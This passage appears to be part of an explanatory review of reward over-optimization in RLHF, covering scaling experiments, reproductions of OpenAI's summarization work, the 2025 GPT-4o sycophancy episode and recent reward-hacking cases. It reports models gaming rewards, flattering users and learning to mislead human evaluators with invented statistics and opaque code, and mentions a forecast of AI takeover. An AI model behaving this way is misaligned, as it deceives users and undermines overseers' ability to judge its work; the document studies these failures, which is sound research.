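Policy size had little effect on over-optimization, though the researchers compared only two sizes. When trained against a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the larger policy did not over-optimize more. These policies were 100 and 500 times as large as their reward model, while InstructGPT's was 29 times as large as its own.

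PPO moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N did for the same improvement, as it had in 2020, but it eventually reached a higher gold score. WebGPT's earlier finding that best-of-64 beat PPO may therefore be due more to tuning or to the reward model's training data than to a general weakness of PPO.

At any given divergence, policies trained with and without the KL penalty had about the same gold score, so the penalty did no more than stopping training early would have. If this was also true in 2020, OpenAI could have replaced its three moderately optimized policies with checkpoints from one unpenalized run, saved at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may depend on their training settings.

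The experiment also can't show what happens when labelers choose an answer that only looks right, because the gold model's choices are correct by definition. The paper's example of this failure is the 2017 robot hand.

### The 2020 pipeline, rebuilt

In 2024, Hugging Face and outside collaborators published *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a reproduction of the 2020 summarization project. They used OpenAI's Reddit data and Pythia, an open family of language models, with four training runs at each of three model sizes. In comparisons judged by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time.

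Two of the runs with 1 billion parameters over-optimized unintentionally. Their policies moved about 50 and 85 nats from the supervised model, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. One summary began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia" and continued almost entirely without spaces. Both runs were successful by the training objective because their total reward was higher than that of the others, even after the KL penalty.

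The penalty coefficient β was 0.05, the same value OpenAI had used in its main runs, where the smaller policy moved only 18 nats. A β that is safe for one reward model can therefore be far too low for another.

GPT-3.5 is an imperfect substitute for human judges. It agreed with the smallest reward models on only about 40% of existing pairs, so a difference in standards could explain part of the low preference rate, though it less easily explains the missing spaces.

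*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The case resembles that of the 2020 policy that kept ending its summaries with "pls halp".

### More labels and repeated retraining

OpenAI's 2020 results suggested that more labels would improve a reward model slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much they can help. They treat optimization as picking the best of several random draws. The best of n draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ is, on average, no more than σ·√(2 log n) above the mean. A set of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers, of which only a fraction p may be relevant to a particular prompt. The average gain in true quality, Δ, therefore satisfies

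Δ ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. While K is smaller than the logarithm, further optimization can still help. Once K exceeds it, the labels contain too little information to support further gains, and the policy risks exploiting errors.

The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score each proxy could produce grew roughly with √(log M), though log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. If the gain in gold score were exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling OpenAI's 2020 dataset of about 65,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only 3%. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training policies, so their results may understate the problems that PPO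 causes.

Labeling the policy's latest outputs should help more than adding labels on earlier outputs. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that if k rounds of retraining divide the distance d equally, the final gold score rises by b·d·log k. The second round adds 0.69·b·d, the third 0.41·b·d and the fourth 0.29·b·d.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran repeated rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 410-million-parameter policy. Over-optimization tended to decrease from round to round, but for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. The reward model did best when trained on all the labels collected so far, as OpenAI's was in 2020. Restarting each policy from the supervised model, as the book project did, was the most robust choice. Policies that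 continued from earlier ones often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

### Are more accurate reward models safer?

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks a fixed set of outputs correctly. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) uses a theoretical comparison to show why this can mislead. The comparison covered reward models that were correct except for one group of answers, whose ranking was reversed. When that group was the best answers, the policy still looked acceptable at a small KL divergence, but its win rate collapsed as the divergence grew. Reward models that ranked the best answers correctly were enough to guide training, even if they were wrong about bad ones. This fits the 2020 experiment, where the reward model's scores seemed to stay useful up to about the 99th percentile of the reference summaries.

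A reward model's accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart its scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that a policy learns slowly if its likely outputs all receive nearly the same score, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. A less accurate reward model with larger differences between scores can improve the policy faster. However, a policy that learns slowly may also take longer to find the reward model's errors.

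Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, directly compared judges' accuracy with training results. The judges were language models that read two stories and chose the better one, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The researchers used these choices to train story-writing policies, and a 32-billion-parameter gold judge rated the results.

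The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained by judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak. In one setup with a reasoning judge, the policy's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, climbed to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the final policy would beat its best version about 15% of the time. The corresponding policy trained by an immediate-answer judge peaked at 961.

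Making the judge larger did help, even when it was already larger than the policy. The comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning judges doesn't prove that reasoning itself was harmful, because the two kinds were trained differently. The gold judge had also learned from Reddit votes, and a limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

Improving the reward and the model together also has limits. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a reward hacking rate of 11.9% even in its best case, which combined the largest model, an improved reward and clean data.

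Papers differ on how certain it is that quality will first rise and then fall. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), calls this pattern "inevitable" for a broad class of methods that select among a model's outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cautions that an imperfect score does not always produce it. For instance, an error that shifts every score equally does no harm because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Quality can also fall from the start.

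### When careful evaluators get worse

A better reward model could not have stopped the summarizers from copying, because the labelers themselves preferred copied text. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary feedback training could make a model more convincing without making it more correct.

The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote computer programs. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers from Upwork and 10 students who knew Python to judge the models' work. The readers had three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run the code and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for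 correct judgments.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model made for that task and another against a general reward model trained on users' votes on chatbot answers. The table compares human judgments before and after PPO training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
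| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs judged correct | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more correct in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, readers did worse than chance.

The imperfect reward was the likely cause of the result. Training the models on actual correctness instead improved correctness and made the models mislead people far less often. Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, because readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540).

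After training, the reading model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and supported them with invented statistics or selected quotations. Nakano and colleagues had warned in 2021 that WebGPT's training might encourage this kind of cherry-picking, but their evidence was weak. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the full set, and the evaluator could see the mistake.

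The programming result tests human feedback less directly, because the reward came from passing the two simplest tests for each problem rather than from human labels. The researchers chose this rule after watching how people checked programs, and it predicted evaluators' judgments almost as well as one evaluator's judgments predicted another's.

In the later experiment, as with copying in 2019, training strengthened whatever people used as a sign of quality, and human approval rose as a result. But copied sentences were more likely to be accurate, and anyone who compared a summary with its source could see the copying. In the later experiment, the sign had little to do with correctness, and people who tried to check the answers still misjudged them. Better pay and closer supervision might have improved the 2019 labels, but they would probably help less in the later experiment unless evaluators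 also had more time or better tools.

### The update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, making it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

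*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's initial explanation. OpenAI used signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to teach its models, and in the GPT-4o update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The people clicking gave feedback as the labelers had in 2019, and probably judged even faster. A flattering answer can please someone immediately and still be bad advice, just as a copied sentence could pass a quick check and still miss the point of an article. In both cases, the feedback had rewarded at least part of the model's behavior.

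The labelers, however, had instructions that gave them grounds to reject some copied summaries, whereas ChatGPT's users were free to approve of whatever they liked. The consequences were also much larger, because the summarizers were a research experiment, while ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. In it, the company promised to change its training methods and the model's standing instructions, and to add further safeguards for honesty.

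Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but compared the longer account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality. Both explanations are OpenAI's own diagnosis and are weaker evidence about the cause than the controlled comparison by Wen and colleagues.

### Rewards that differ from their design

The 2019 sign error was a mistake in the reward code, whereas the chemists who reversed a toxicity score in 2022 did so deliberately. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a closer match to the 2019 accident. Its system optimized a model's written instructions instead of its parameters, and corrupted labels caused it to remove correct compliance rules. As in 2019, the optimizer worked properly but received wrong information. The damage was easier to inspect than changes to a network's parameters because people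 could read the instructions.

Raychev and colleagues found a harmless error of this type in their own project. They had given their reasoning judges a bonus for choosing the same story when the two stories appeared in the opposite order. The bonus doubled the reward of every correct answer in a group. The program then subtracted the group's average reward m and divided by its standard deviation s, so that for any reward x,

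(2x − 2m) / (2s) = (x − m) / s

Because the doubling cancels out, the judges learned almost exactly what they would have without the bonus. The raw rewards still changed, so a researcher who looked only at them could easily have believed the bonus worked.

Hugging Face's collaborators also warn about using the same marker to end a text and to fill the empty space after it, as many programs do. Because training ignores the filler, it also ignores the end marker, and the model often keeps writing when it should stop. This could worsen feedback-trained models' tendency to write too much, even if the labelers and the reward model are sound.

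### Gaming the grade in late 2026

Recent failures often involve rewards that give points for looking competent. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that received separate points for searching, citing sources and using the right format. It earned those points while its rate of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum length of its answers did not stop the decline, and the researchers concluded that the structure of the reward caused it.

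In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions added citations, legal jargon and an average of 86 words to its answers. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. Accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33% early in training, between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while the training reward rose. The recorded KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a KL limit based on OpenAI's 2020 curve would have given no warning.

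Both rewards had obvious weaknesses, and better graders could probably have caught these failures. Gao and colleagues were more concerned about models that might one day deliberately manipulate their reward models. They thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas might fail for stronger ones.

In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a co-author of OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 papers, described a "high risk" that AI systems would take over within three years (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems would control what happens on Earth and people would be unable to stop them. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who organized the lectures, also spoke. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, calls both men's messages "chilling".

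The experiments since 2022 give little support to the three-year forecast. They show that training can reward deceptive or useless behavior, but the models did not try to take control of anything. Christiano himself argued in an interview (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026) that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would keep helping through the next few generations of models. For superintelligence, he thought no single current approach had a better than even chance of keeping people in control, and the hope was that AI systems would find a solution.
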